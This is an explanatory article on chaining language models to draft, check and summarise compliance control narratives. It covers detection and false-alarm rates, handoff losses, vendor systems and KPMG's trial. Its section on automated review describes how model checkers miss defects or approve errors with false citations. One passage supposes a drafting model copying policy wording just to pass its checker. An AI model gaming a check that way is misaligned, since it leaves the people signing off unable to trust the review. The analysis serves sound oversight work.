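# Using one AI model to check another's output in compliance and audit work, and the limits of chained automated review

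## Controls, control narratives and automated review

Companies keep written accounts of the procedures they use to comply with rules on financial reporting, data protection and security. Auditors and compliance staff check these accounts and whether people follow them. Language models now do part of this work. One model may draft the description of a procedure, a second may compare the draft with company policy, and a third may summarize what the second flagged for a person to sign. A sequence in which each model works on the previous one's output is called a chain. How far the person signing can rely on the summary depends on how many real faults the chain finds and what happens to them between the first draft and the signature.

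### Policies, controls and narratives

*An Introduction to Internal Control*, from the US federal government's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines internal control roughly as an organisation's whole system of rules, processes and procedures for running efficiently, reporting accurately and complying with the law. COSO, a committee of US accounting and auditing bodies whose framework many companies follow, divides controls into policies and procedures. A policy states what management or the board wants done, and a procedure is the action that carries it out. In daily use, people tend to use "control" only for a procedure that exists to prevent or detect a particular failure.

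Suppose a company's access policy has two rules. Leavers must lose their system access within one business day. Every quarter, someone who cannot grant access must review who has it. Closing a leaver's account is a preventive control because it stops a former employee from getting in. The quarterly review is a detective control, meant to find accounts that should have been closed but were not. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) emphasises prevention, though most organisations need both.

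The company also has a control narrative, the written account of how a control works, who performs it, when, and what record it leaves. According to the narrative, IT disables a leaver's access "promptly" and a manager reviews access quarterly. The company's log of IT tickets covers 25 leavers, three of whom kept their access for nine days. The log is source evidence, the term for all the records a narrative is about: logs, tickets, contracts and the text of the policy.

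A defect is a failure of a narrative or a control to meet the policy, whether or not anyone notices it. The example has three defects. The narrative uses the word "promptly" instead of a deadline. It identifies the reviewer only as "a manager", who could be the same person who approves access requests. And three people could still log in more than a week after they should have lost access. The first two defects are faults in the wording, so anyone can find them by comparing the narrative with the policy. The late removals show up only in the log.

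A flag is a human or machine reviewer's marking of something as a possible defect, and it can be right or wrong. An exception is a flagged departure from policy recorded for the summary.

### Design and operation

Auditors test whether a control is designed well and whether it operates as designed, and the three defects include failures of both kinds. *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, sets out both tests for audits of those companies' financial-reporting controls. To test design effectiveness, auditors ask whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. To test operating effectiveness, they ask whether it does operate that way and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

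If the narrative is accurate, the word "promptly" is a failure in the control's design, because IT staff could close an account on the fourth day, follow the procedure as written, and still break the policy. But IT may work to a one-day deadline that the writer left out, in which case the control is sound and only the document is wrong. A reader can't tell from the text which is true, or whether the manager has the power to grant access.

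The late removals need no such interpretation, because three accounts stayed open for nine days regardless of how the narrative is worded. The company could rewrite the sentence to read "within one business day", which would fix the wording but leave the log unchanged. The quarterly review probably wouldn't help either, because an account that stays open nine days too long is usually closed before the next review.

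Under GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the auditor first comes to understand the design of the controls and determines whether the organisation has implemented them as designed. The auditor then tests only the controls that pass on both counts, to see whether they operate effectively. Comparing a narrative with a policy is part of the first of these steps.

The PCAOB ranks the usual tests of a control from weakest to strongest: asking people about it, watching it, inspecting the documents it produces, and performing it again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. A narrative probably belongs near the weak end, since it is in effect somebody's written answer to the question "how does this work?" Auditors also do walkthroughs, in which they follow one transaction from start to finish using the same documents and systems as the staff. A walkthrough is good at exposing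 a missing or badly designed step but is unlikely to catch occasional lapses. An auditor who traced one of the 25 leavers at random would have a 12% chance of picking a late removal.

Under AS 2201, a control can be effective without operating perfectly every time, so three late removals in 25 do not automatically make this one ineffective. The auditor would have to judge how much they matter. The policy in the example sets a limit of one business day for every leaver, so each late removal still departs from the policy.

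### Preparer and reviewer

The rule that the access reviewer must not be able to grant access reflects a suspicion that people who check their own work tend to approve it. Audit firms apply the same suspicion to themselves. Under PCAOB's *AS 1215*, an audit file must show who performed the work, who reviewed it and when, in enough detail for an experienced auditor new to the job to follow what happened. The file must also keep information that contradicts the final conclusion on significant findings.

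PCAOB's *AS 1220* also requires a second senior auditor, the engagement quality reviewer, to evaluate the team's significant judgements and approve the report before the firm releases it. The reviewer must be independent of the client and know enough to have led the audit. The reviewer may not make decisions for the team and, except at some firms, may not have led either of the two previous audits.

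All this costs money, and it is worthwhile only if the reviewer differs from the preparer in a way that helps catch errors. The reviewer might have different information, different work habits that lead to different mistakes, or different incentives, with no stake in the draft being right. The rules deal most directly with incentives. They do less about information, because the quality reviewer works from discussions with the audit team and the team's own documentation, and so sees the client largely as the team has described it.

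In an experiment by Michele Frank and Vicky Hoffman of the University of Pittsburgh, information that came with a draft swayed experienced reviewers. Bloomberg BNA reported that 119 managers and senior managers from two of the Big Four accounting firms, with nine years' experience on average, reviewed a hypothetical senior auditor's judgement about the value of a client's inventory. Half saw a recommendation to write nothing down, and half saw one to write down $1.2 million. Some also learned that the senior had found the client's controller either extremely pleasant or arrogant and condescending. These reviewers relied more on the senior's judgement, when they might have been expected to discount it. Reviewers who had the same working papers but knew nothing of the senior's feelings stayed closer to the evidence, according to Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don't Make Up for Personal Biases*.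 This was one online study of one made-up case, but its participants did this kind of review for a living.

Human reviewers are the natural benchmark for automated ones, but they have other weaknesses too. Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005), in *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, found that reviewers were overconfident in their judgements about errors in working papers, and that senior auditors were no better calibrated than junior staff.

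### A language model as the reviewer

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. It writes an answer by repeating this prediction, and further training makes its answers follow instructions. The output is nearly always fluent, and it is easy to mistake fluency for accuracy. Sara James, who trains auditors in report writing, describes in *AI Common Sense* (2026) an internal audit team that proudly showed her its reports from before and after it adopted a model. Both sets had serious flaws, though the newer reports had fewer typos.

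Using a model as a judge means giving it another model's output, along with criteria or a scoring guide, and asking for a verdict (*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, 2026). In compliance work, the criteria are the policy, the output is the narrative, and the verdict is a flag or a pass, usually with a reason. The judging model, or checker, works only from the documents in its input and what it learned in training, so it cannot consult the ticket log unless someone supplies it.

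The assumptions behind human review therefore need re-examining when a model does the checking. A checking model has no client to please, but it may receive only the documents the drafting model had, or fewer. The two models may well make the same mistakes, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts the correlation between judges' errors as one component of their reliability.

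Language models are now mostly evaluated by other models, and researchers have tested these judges heavily. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models, including the strongest of April 2026. They found that some judges were highly consistent but badly biased. Two were more than 95% reliable on repeated runs, yet clearly favoured one answer because of its position, first or second, in the pair. These judges were choosing between two chatbot answers, which a checker reading a control narrative doesn't do, so this particular bias may not carry over. But getting the same result from a checker twice still shows only that it is stable, since it can make the same mistake every time.

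### Detection, misses and false alarms

A checker can miss real defects or wrongly flag sound items, and a single accuracy figure does not separate the two errors. The detection rate is the share of real defects that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two properties of a judge using sensitivity and specificity. The paper treats a correct answer as the "positive" case, so the detection rate for defects corresponds to its specificity, and the false alarm rate to one minus its sensitivity.

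The following figures illustrate the two rates and, like the leaver example, are invented. A company has 1,000 control narratives, and 50 of them contain a defect that is visible in the documents supplied to the checker. Each defective narrative counts as one defect. The checker detects 80% of these defects and wrongly flags 10% of the sound narratives.

| Invented figures | Flagged | Passed | Total |
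|---|---|---|---|
| Narratives with a visible defect | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound narratives | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The checker misses 10 defects and raises 135 flags, 95 of which are false. About seven in ten of the flags a person reviews will therefore be false, even though the false alarm rate is only 10%, because sound narratives outnumber defective ones by 19 to one. The share of narratives flagged is also a poor guide to the share that are defective, since the checker flags 13.5% of them and only 5% are defective.

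Raw agreement with the truth is even less help. The checker gives the right verdict on 895 narratives out of 1,000, or 89.5%. A checker that passed everything without reading a word would be right on 950, or 95%, and would find no defects at all. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could remain:

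κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is how often the checker's verdicts would match the truth if it assigned its 135 flags at random. That comes to about 82.9%, so the assumed checker has a kappa of about 0.39. The checker that passes everything has a kappa of zero. Such gaps between raw agreement and kappa are common in practice. On a widely used set of human comparisons between chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for each of the 21 models. A vendor's claim that its checker "agrees with experts 90% of the time" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many items were defective and how many of those the checker caught.

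The figure of 50 is also limited to defects that are visible in what the checker receives. A checker given the narrative and the policy has a fair chance of catching "promptly" and the unspecified manager. Unless someone adds the ticket log, the three late removals are not among the 50, and the 80% detection rate does not apply to them.

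## How the stages are connected in practice

Whether anyone finds the three late removals depends largely on how the company connects its models. The simplest chain has three models in a row. The table applies this chain to the leaver example, again with invented details.

| Stage | What goes in | Instruction | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Notes of an interview with IT staff, last year's narrative, a template | Describe who performs the control, when, and what record it leaves | A control narrative |
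| Checker | The narrative and the access policy | List every point where the narrative departs from the policy | Flags, each with the policy rule, the sentence at fault and a reason |
| Summariser | The flags on all 1,000 narratives | Report the main exceptions in two pages for the person signing | A summary |

The ticket log exists, but in this version nobody has given it to any of the models.

### What each handoff leaves out

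The interview notes are not passed on at the first handoff, so the checker never sees them. The notes may show whether the drafter wrote "promptly" in place of a specific deadline, but without them the checker can report only that the word does not match the policy. Any doubts the drafter had are also lost unless the template has a place for them.

The second handoff omits everything the checker did not flag. In the leaver example, the checker ought to produce two flags, one for "promptly" and one for "a manager". These do not show whether the checker compared the other sentences with the policy and found them sound, or skipped them. The company could ask for a verdict on every rule instead, but it would then have much more output to deal with.

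The wording of the checker's instructions makes a large difference to how many errors it finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed manuscripts that contained 145 verified errors. The same models detected 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% with one that stressed verification. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably find more.

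Under the previous section's assumed figures, the summariser receives 135 flags at the last handoff, and 95 of them are false. It doesn't have the narratives, so it has little basis for telling which, and it has only two pages for its summary. It might reduce the two flags on the leaver narrative to half a line about unclear wording in access controls, and the person signing would not learn that one of them concerned who may review access.

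*Agent Gym* (2026) describes a compliance system that processes invoices, work authorisation forms and emails in nine stages. It classifies each document, extracts the data, runs four rounds of validation, standardises the line items, issues a decision and writes a log. Every stage saves a numbered file, so a person can find the stage where information went missing.

The same system skips the remaining checks once a validation stage rejects a document. This saves money when the only question is whether to accept an invoice, but it would be harmful in a review of narratives. A narrative checker that stopped at "promptly" would never reach "a manager", and whoever corrected the first fault might reasonably think the narrative was now fine.

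### What the checker can see

The checker needs the ticket log to catch the late removals. Supplying such records is easy for one control but takes a lot of work for 1,000, because each narrative has its own records and a person or another model must decide which ones are relevant.

Some defects can be found only by comparing two documents. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is a case study in which AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, repeatedly inspected the specifications of a system with several linked components. In the early rounds, each agent checked a single file in isolation. In later rounds, agents loaded the specification of the component that produced some data together with that of the component that used it, and compared the two. The study can't show how much this helped, because errors were being fixed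 and the audit was changing at the same time.

A checker with access to the evidence may also fail to use it properly. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data and had a model check the table against the source documents. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. The researchers had also swapped entries between columns and between rows, and the model approved all 40 affected cells and gave page numbers for them. Newer models may well do better, but the page numbers are a problem at any detection rate, because a reviewer in a hurry would take them as a sign that the model had checked the source.

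### Flagging, rewriting and sending work back

A chain can stop once the checker has marked a problem, or it can go on to correct the text. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) describes a common arrangement of the second kind, in which one model writes a draft, another criticises it and a third revises it using the criticism. This appeals to compliance departments because they end up with a clean document.

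In the leaver example, the clean document would be worse than the draft. Suppose a model replaces "promptly" with "within one business day". The narrative now matches the policy, so no flag remains and the summariser has nothing to report. But the model had no evidence that IT meets this deadline, and the log shows that IT sometimes misses it. The edit has turned a vague sentence into a specific one that may well be false, whereas a flag would have left the question for a person to settle.

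Revision is unreliable even where the right answer is known. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) cites earlier work on four model families and four benchmarks, in which revisions made after an error was flagged were wrong 53% to 94% of the time. In the paper's own experiments, models that reviewed their own answers detected more errors than any other arrangement, but final accuracy did not improve significantly. They also rejected 35% of their own correct answers. The weakest reviewer changed none of 100 final answers and doubled the amount of text the models had to process. The paper concludes that the result depends on how capable the reviewer is, so a strong checker's corrections might deserve more trust than these figures suggest.

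The revising model also has to judge whether each flag is correct, as the paper on draft-verify-revise pipelines points out. With the assumed figures, a reviser that acted on every flag would change 95 narratives that had no errors.

The chain could instead send the draft back to the drafter, which still has the interview notes and might find the real deadline there. This seems clearly better than letting the checker guess. But the drafter could copy the policy's wording just to get past the checker, and the company would want to keep the original flag whatever happens to the draft. The chain also needs a limit on the number of rounds and a rule for handling any disagreement that remains after the last one.

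### Shared models, prompts and indexes

Building every stage from the same parts is cheaper than building each one separately. One model can do all the work. *Agent Gym*, for example, describes a system that runs all nine of its stages through a single agent. Stages can also share parts of their prompts, such as the definition of an exception. If that definition is too narrow, the checker will ignore small departures from policy, and the summariser will leave out any that the checker does report.

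Stages can also share a document index, a searchable store from which software retrieves passages that look relevant and adds them to a model's input. Suppose the search returns the one-day rule but misses the rule about who may review access. The drafter writes that "a manager" may do it, and the checker passes the sentence because it finds no rule against it. Both models did a reasonable job with the passages they received. Replacing the checker with a model from another company would not help, because the new one would get the same passages. Two checkers relying on this index would probably reach a false agreement, in which both accept the same false claim and neither flags it.

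### Parallel and series

Checkers work in parallel when each judges the same item separately and a flag from any one of them counts, so adding a checker can only increase the number of defects found. Stages work in series when a flag survives only if every later stage passes it on. Each added stage can therefore only reduce the number of defects still flagged at the end.

The assumed checker detects 80% of the 50 visible defects and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound narratives. This example adds a second checker with the same rates, whose errors are unrelated to the first one's. It also assumes that the summariser keeps 90% of the flags it receives, true or false, a figure that is invented as well.

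| Invented figures | Defects still flagged, of 50 | False flags, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 40 | 95 |
| Two checkers, either flag counts | 48 | about 181 |
| Two checkers, both must flag | 32 | about 10 |
| One checker, then the summariser | 36 | about 86 |

Two checkers in parallel both miss a defect only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they find 48 of the 50. But they also raise about 229 flags in total, nearly four in five of them false. Requiring both to agree removes almost all the false flags but misses 18 of the defects. In the last row, the summariser drops four defects that the checker had found, and nobody later in the chain knows about them.

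What the second checker receives matters more than the order in which the checkers run. If it reads the 865 narratives that the first checker passed, it should catch eight of the ten missed defects, the same result as the parallel arrangement. If it reads only the 135 narratives that the first checker flagged, to remove false flags, it can't catch any of the missed defects. A company could describe either design as "two-stage AI review".

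The second row of the table is a best case. If both checkers made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing and the chain would be back at 40 defects and 95 false flags. Real pairs probably fall in between. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared several ways of arranging a review over 900 sessions. Combining a review by a different model with a review of another kind covered 56.7% of the known errors, while two reviews of that other kind covered 42.7%. A single model wrote all the reviewed material, so the gap might be different for other drafters.

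A panel can also vote. *AudAgent* (2025), a tool that checks whether AI agents comply with privacy policies, has several models separately translate a policy into structured rules, then combines their versions by voting and merging. Voting suits this task because the goal is one agreed reading of the policy, but it is riskier for finding defects, since the majority can outvote a single checker that is right.

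Experiments also show losses from one stage to the next. *Reviewer Capability* cites a pipeline in which one model planned, another carried out the plan and a third reviewed the result. The reviewer was more precise than a group of models commenting on each other's work (0.861 against 0.644), but the pipeline performed worse than the group because the reviewer's criticisms were less likely to affect the final answer.

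People can review the work at several points in the chain. A person between the checker and the summariser would read all 135 flags and could look up the narratives behind them. This takes time, but the person sees all 40 true flags before the summariser can omit any. A person at the end reads only the two-page summary. Neither would see any of the ten defects the checker missed without also reading some of the narratives that passed. A gate is a check between stages that can stop or correct an output before the next stage uses it, and it may be a person, a model or an ordinary program.

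### Systems on the market

Several firms now sell or use systems of this general kind. The descriptions below come mostly from the firms themselves, which say much more about speed, coverage and human oversight than about detection rates.

PwC's product comes closest to the three-stage chain. According to PwC's *Internal Audit Orchestration Suite*, one toolkit helps auditors assess whether controls match the risks they are meant to address and identify possible design gaps. Dynamic Testing helps write test procedures, organises evidence and identifies potential exceptions, with links to the source documents. Another agent helps draft descriptions of issues and plans for fixing them, and a reporting module gathers the results for management. PwC is releasing the suite in waves, starting with fieldwork, and says that auditors guide the review and assess the outputs throughout.

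The links to source documents are useful because they let a reviewer check what one stage passed to the next against the originals. But PwC's planning module can also help generate the test steps and the lists of documents to request. If such a list omits the ticket log, the testing tool won't find any late removals, however well it works.

KPMG's system would let software direct more of the work. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) reported in April that the firm would pilot "orchestration agents", which oversee other AI tools, choose the agents for a task and launch the next steps. The firm planned to use them first in auditing the value of physical assets, such as equipment and warehouses, and in testing revenue processes. In a chain like this, a model may decide which checks a document goes through, so a reviewer needs a record of those checks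 as well as the result.

KPMG launched its KPMG Clara intelligence platform in the United States in November 2026. Umesh (2026) reported in *KPMG launches AI-enabled audit platform in the US* that it places specialised agents inside audit procedures, automates routine tasks and initial documentation, and can analyse every transaction instead of a sample. The firm plans to use it in all its private company audits from 2027. KPMG (2026) says that auditors "direct and review agent-orchestrated workflows". On its website, KPMG also calls Clara a "glass-box" system because the agents document their reasoning at every step. These records should help a reviewer trace an error, but they are still model output and, like the page numbers in the data extraction experiment, need to be checked against the evidence.

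Cherry Hill Advisory, a smaller US firm, announced a team of 19 AI agents in July 2026. Cherry Hill Advisory (2026) says the agents cover scoping, the workplan, audit quality, fieldwork, findings and the organisation of evidence, while experienced practitioners lead every engagement. One of its tools predicts risks by running three AI models in parallel. Gaetano (2026) reports in *Cherry Hill Advisory debuts AI agent-led EQAs* that in September the firm began offering external quality assessments, which are outside reviews of a company's internal audit department, by a team made up mainly of AI agents.

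The software company Caseware sells a narrower tool, Engagement Review Agent, which it launched in the Netherlands in November 2026. The agent reads linked workpapers, checklists and financial statements and flags inconsistencies and missing information. Bacudo (2026) reported in *Caseware launches engagement review agent for auditors* that it leaves decisions and approvals to the audit team. Caseware designed it to save three to four hours per engagement, but time saved does not measure how many real problems it finds.

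Most published evaluations of policy checkers test small prototypes. The prototype in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) turns a lending policy into machine-readable rules, then tests each application against them. It detected most of the known exceptions and some that manual reviewers had missed, but it occasionally raised false alarms and tended to read the policy strictly. The test covered one policy framework and a limited number of applications. The prototype also has a handoff between its own two steps, so a rule lost in the first would not be applied in the second.

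### Project Exponential

KPMG's Project Exponential is the most complete trial that a large firm has described. During 2026, the firm used more than 100 AI agents to carry out every phase of an audit of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies listed in London, while its accountants carried out the conventional audit. KPMG did not use the agents' work to sign off the accounts, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

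Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior staff built the system in four months. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. People set the agents' objectives and supplied information about the company and from previous audits. They also checked the work throughout and signed off the results of the trial, according to *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026). The trial therefore involved much more human review than an audit in which a person sees only the final summary.

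Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in the UK, said the agents' audit matched the normal one "in most cases" (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*). In some areas, she said, the agents went deeper than the accountants and asked "better questions". The agents could test all the data where the firm might once have taken a sample. She said the trial had reinforced her view that audits need human judgement, and that she did not think AI would ever run one.

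At one point an auditor had to step in because an agent had failed to match regulations with the company's documents. The checker in the leaver example does a similar task when it compares a rule with a text. The system handled its own failure fairly well if the agent reported that it could not make the match, but if the auditor noticed by chance, other failed matches may have gone unseen. The system logs every interaction with a timestamp, so KPMG may be able to tell which happened.

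KPMG has not published error rates for the trial, so "in most cases" is hard to interpret, as any raw agreement figure would be. An error that both the agents and the accountants missed would count as a match. Burnet's remarks suggest that the agents were sometimes right when the two disagreed. The account also comes from the firm that built the system, although Burnet was open about its limits.

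KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits before it considers wider use. Burnet cautioned that few companies have data clean enough for AI on this scale, and that the technology cannot yet handle thousands of audits. PwC has also tested full AI audits alongside human ones. The UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, has said that auditors remain accountable for explaining and verifying AI output. The extended trial would give KPMG a much better basis for estimating misses and false alarms if it records who was right each time the agents and the accountants disagreed, and looks for errors that both missed.

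## Errors that begin in the draft

A drafting model writes a control narrative from the material it receives. In the leaver example, this is the interview notes, last year's narrative and a template. The model usually repeats what is in the notes when they settle a point, and otherwise tends to fill in what such narratives normally contain. The finished sentence reads the same in both cases.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) measured how often two fairly small models filled the gaps when their reference material covered only part of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

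Hardly anyone has published such measurements for control narratives. *Using generative AI to assist in writing IT compliance documentation*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, found that AI made these documents easier and faster to write, especially for people with little experience, but noted a lack of research on how to do this well. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), none of the participants who evaluated a risk assessment written by Llama 2, now a very old model, thought it trustworthy. Most of the evidence below comes from related tasks. The leaver example, including its new details, is invented.

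### The usual control instead of the real one

Suppose the interview notes record that IT closes a departing employee's account when that person's manager asks. The model might instead draft the more familiar kind of procedure that many companies use: "HR notifies IT of each departure, and IT disables access within one business day."

The policy calls for that control, but the company doesn't have it. In practice, an account stays open if a manager forgets to ask for it to be closed, which may be how three leavers kept their access for nine days. Like a reviser's unsupported edit to "promptly", the false sentence agrees with the policy, so the check doesn't flag it.

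Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested this tendency on four business processes, one of them an internal audit. They reversed or shuffled the steps in each process, then asked ten language models to produce a formal model of the altered version. The language models clearly reverted to the usual process in 27 of 80 attempts when working from written descriptions and in 20 of 80 when working from event logs. An instruction to disregard background knowledge and rely only on the input reduced these counts to 13 and 10.

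Some of the altered processes made little sense. One began by confirming an order and ended with the customer's first inquiry, which a model might reasonably take for a mistake. Real controls usually depart from the norm in smaller ways, so a model has less to correct, but its corrections are harder to notice. The results for logs suggest that giving the drafter the ticket log as well as the interview notes would help somewhat.

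### An invented step or owner

The notes might record that someone reviews access every quarter, but not who. If the template requires an owner for the control, the model has to enter something. It might enter "internal controls manager", which the checker would pass because the title is plausible and seems to satisfy the rule that the reviewer must not be able to grant access.

Required fields can make a model much more likely to invent an answer. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models about social media posts whose replies were not visible, and varied only the format of the answer. GPT-5.5 invented a public reaction in 2% of trials when it could answer in prose, and in all 40 trials when it had to fill in required fields. Ten of the 13 models invented an answer every time they had to fill in the fields. Adding an "insufficient evidence" option solved the problem for GPT-5.5, but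 all nine models with downloadable weights still invented answers in at least 60% of trials.

The type of field also affected whether the model made up an answer. When a support ticket had no transcript of the call, GPT-5.5 always picked a mood for the customer from a fixed list, but in a free-text field for a quotation, it never made one up and wrote that none was available. A control template with a fixed list of frequencies ("daily", "weekly", "quarterly") may therefore be riskier than one with a blank line.

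Usman also found that when the fields were required, telling models not to infer the missing information made no difference for four of the six models. A company could find that its drafting instruction works when the output is ordinary prose, then lose the benefit by switching to a form with required fields. Newer models may behave differently. The three Claude models in the study varied a great deal, and Haiku, the smallest, refused in every trial to fill in the required fields.

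Ordinary software can make the same mistake. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes an anti-money-laundering system that drafts passages for reports to regulators. Its fixed template produced the sentence "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)" for alerts based on an overall indicator, for which the system had identified no transactions.

Invented facts are less of a problem when the model can ask for missing information. Lauritsen and Westermann (*In With the Old*, 2026) had GPT-4o list the details missing from 15 flawed letters and contracts, answered its questions, and then had it write corrected versions. None of the corrected versions contained an invented fact, but only one of the five employment contracts followed the instructions.

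### A missing condition

Both wording defects in the leaver narrative could be omissions. The notes may have given IT's deadline, which the drafting model shortened to "promptly", and may have described the reviewer as a manager outside IT, which it shortened to "a manager". A checker can find these gaps because the policy has a rule about each point.

Other omissions leave no such gap. Suppose that, according to the notes, the process covers only employees and nobody has a set procedure for contractors. If the draft refers to "leavers", it appears to cover everyone, and a reader could not tell from the sentence or the policy that contractors are excluded.

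Omissions were much more common than fabrications in Liu, Silva and colleagues' *DoGBench* (2026), which tested AI agents on writing user documentation for software. Of 1,267 drafts, 45.5% left out something the reader needed to finish the task, while 6.1% contained fabricated content. In about a third of cases, the agent stopped before finding the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. These agents could search the whole code repository, whereas a drafter with only a page of interview notes has less to find but can't look for more.

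The nearest direct measurement is in *From Regulation to Implementation* (Bücheler, Watson and Richards, 2026), in which five models produced 800 compliance documents. Half were data protection impact assessments, which EU law requires for high-risk uses of personal data. The assessments always covered some required items, such as the categories of data and the risks identified, but on average they included compliance mechanisms less than half the time. Some models also left out how long the data would be kept or what risk would remain.

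The other half were digital passports for batteries, which follow a fixed list of fields. The models included almost every required item in these passports, but only 13 of the 400 files passed full technical validation. Detailed instructions also made the impact assessments more alike from one run to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.51 for consistency when given the text of the law and 0.77 when given a list of 21 required items.

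A detailed template therefore seems likely to reduce omissions, but Usman's results suggest that it could also lead to more invented details. Bücheler and colleagues scored whether the required content was present and complete, so a made-up retention period might well score higher than a blank.

### A superseded policy

Last year's narrative shows the drafting model the expected style and level of detail, but it may also describe old rules. If the access policy used to allow five business days, the model could copy "within five business days" into the new draft. A checker with the current policy should catch this easily, but one whose document index returns the old version would find that the draft matches the policy.

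Models readily follow outdated documents. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without any documents. When the researchers gave it one outdated document per question, it got 74 of those 83 wrong.

The models in the experiment had already learned the right answer. A drafting model has probably never seen a company's internal policy, so it has even less basis for rejecting an old copy. Putting dates on the documents helped only a little. But after the researchers stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the larger models switched to the current answer almost every time, which is a reason to record the end date of each policy version.

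### Gaps in a password policy

Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025), in *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?*, studied drafts that a computer would apply directly. They gave models password policies in plain English and asked for the Linux configuration file to enforce each one. Each model wrote five files per policy, and the researchers compared these with one another and with a correct version they had written by hand.

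The same policy often led to different files. The paper illustrates the danger with a hypothetical policy that doesn't say how often people must change their passwords. A model might write 90 days in one file and 180 in another, so two machines in the same company would enforce different rules. Each file would look complete on its own, and a reviewer who saw only one would not know the model had chosen the number.

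A setting the model left out was just as hard to see, because Linux silently applies its default. One old model, Bloom, returned only blank files. It scored 100% for consistency, and it did reasonably well on accuracy because the defaults were often what the policy required.

Some models also invented settings that don't exist. These did no harm, because Linux ignores settings it doesn't recognise. Nothing automatically filters out an invented step in a control narrative, and a person who reads it will probably believe it.

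Vaidya and colleagues say they gave the models a link to the official documentation. Accuracy improved for only one, OpenAI's o3-mini, and stayed the same or fell for the rest, but a model that couldn't open the link couldn't have used the documentation. All these models are now old, but a newer one would still have to guess at a number that the policy doesn't contain.

### Why the first stage matters most

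The draft determines what later steps in the chain examine. Suppose the finance team closes leavers' accounts in the payroll system, but the draft covers only the accounts that IT manages. The checker then has no sentence about payroll to compare with the policy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar failure to detect omissions in models that checked clinical notes.

The draft also affects which evidence people collect and which questions they ask. If it names the IT ticket as the control's record, an auditor will ask for IT tickets, which may show nothing about payroll. If its narrative focuses on how fast IT works, the auditor is likely to ask about IT's speed, when the real weakness may be that nobody tells IT who has left.

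Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, traced errors through chains of three models. A Planner proposed an answer, an Executor solved the question after seeing that answer, and a Critic reviewed or revised the result. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled these roles in eight combinations. The questions were all multiple choice, with 263 from standardised exams (AGIEval), 127 on programming (PythonIO) and 283 on formal logic (LogiQA). The table shows how often each model was wrong as the Planner.

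| Planner | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% |

Barrak concludes that the "vast majority" of failures the chain could not recover from began with the Planner, but gives no figure. The method of assigning blame also favours this conclusion, because Barrak blames a later stage only for turning a right answer into a wrong one. Any question too hard for all three models therefore counts against the Planner.

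The final scores are more mixed. On AGIEval, Gemini was the Planner in three chains and gave 58 wrong answers out of 789. Those chains ended with about 57, so the later stages made almost no difference overall. GPT-4o was the Planner in two chains and gave 213 wrong answers out of 526, but the later stages repaired well over half of these errors, leaving about 84 wrong answers.

They could do so because every stage had the full question and could work out the answer for itself. A checker can't work out from an access policy how IT really closes accounts, so the puzzles probably make a bad first stage look easier to recover from than it would be in audit work. The comparison is also loose because the "plan" was only a first answer, whereas a draft narrative makes many separate statements, and a checker may catch some of the false ones.

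Studies of more open-ended tasks also find errors at the start. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), failures in hand-designed agent systems were concentrated in the early steps, and early errors were especially hard to trace. Failures were more spread out in CaptainAgent, a system that assembled its own team of agents for each task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed CaptainAgent runs and found that 20% had gone wrong at the outset because the manager gave the group the wrong task.

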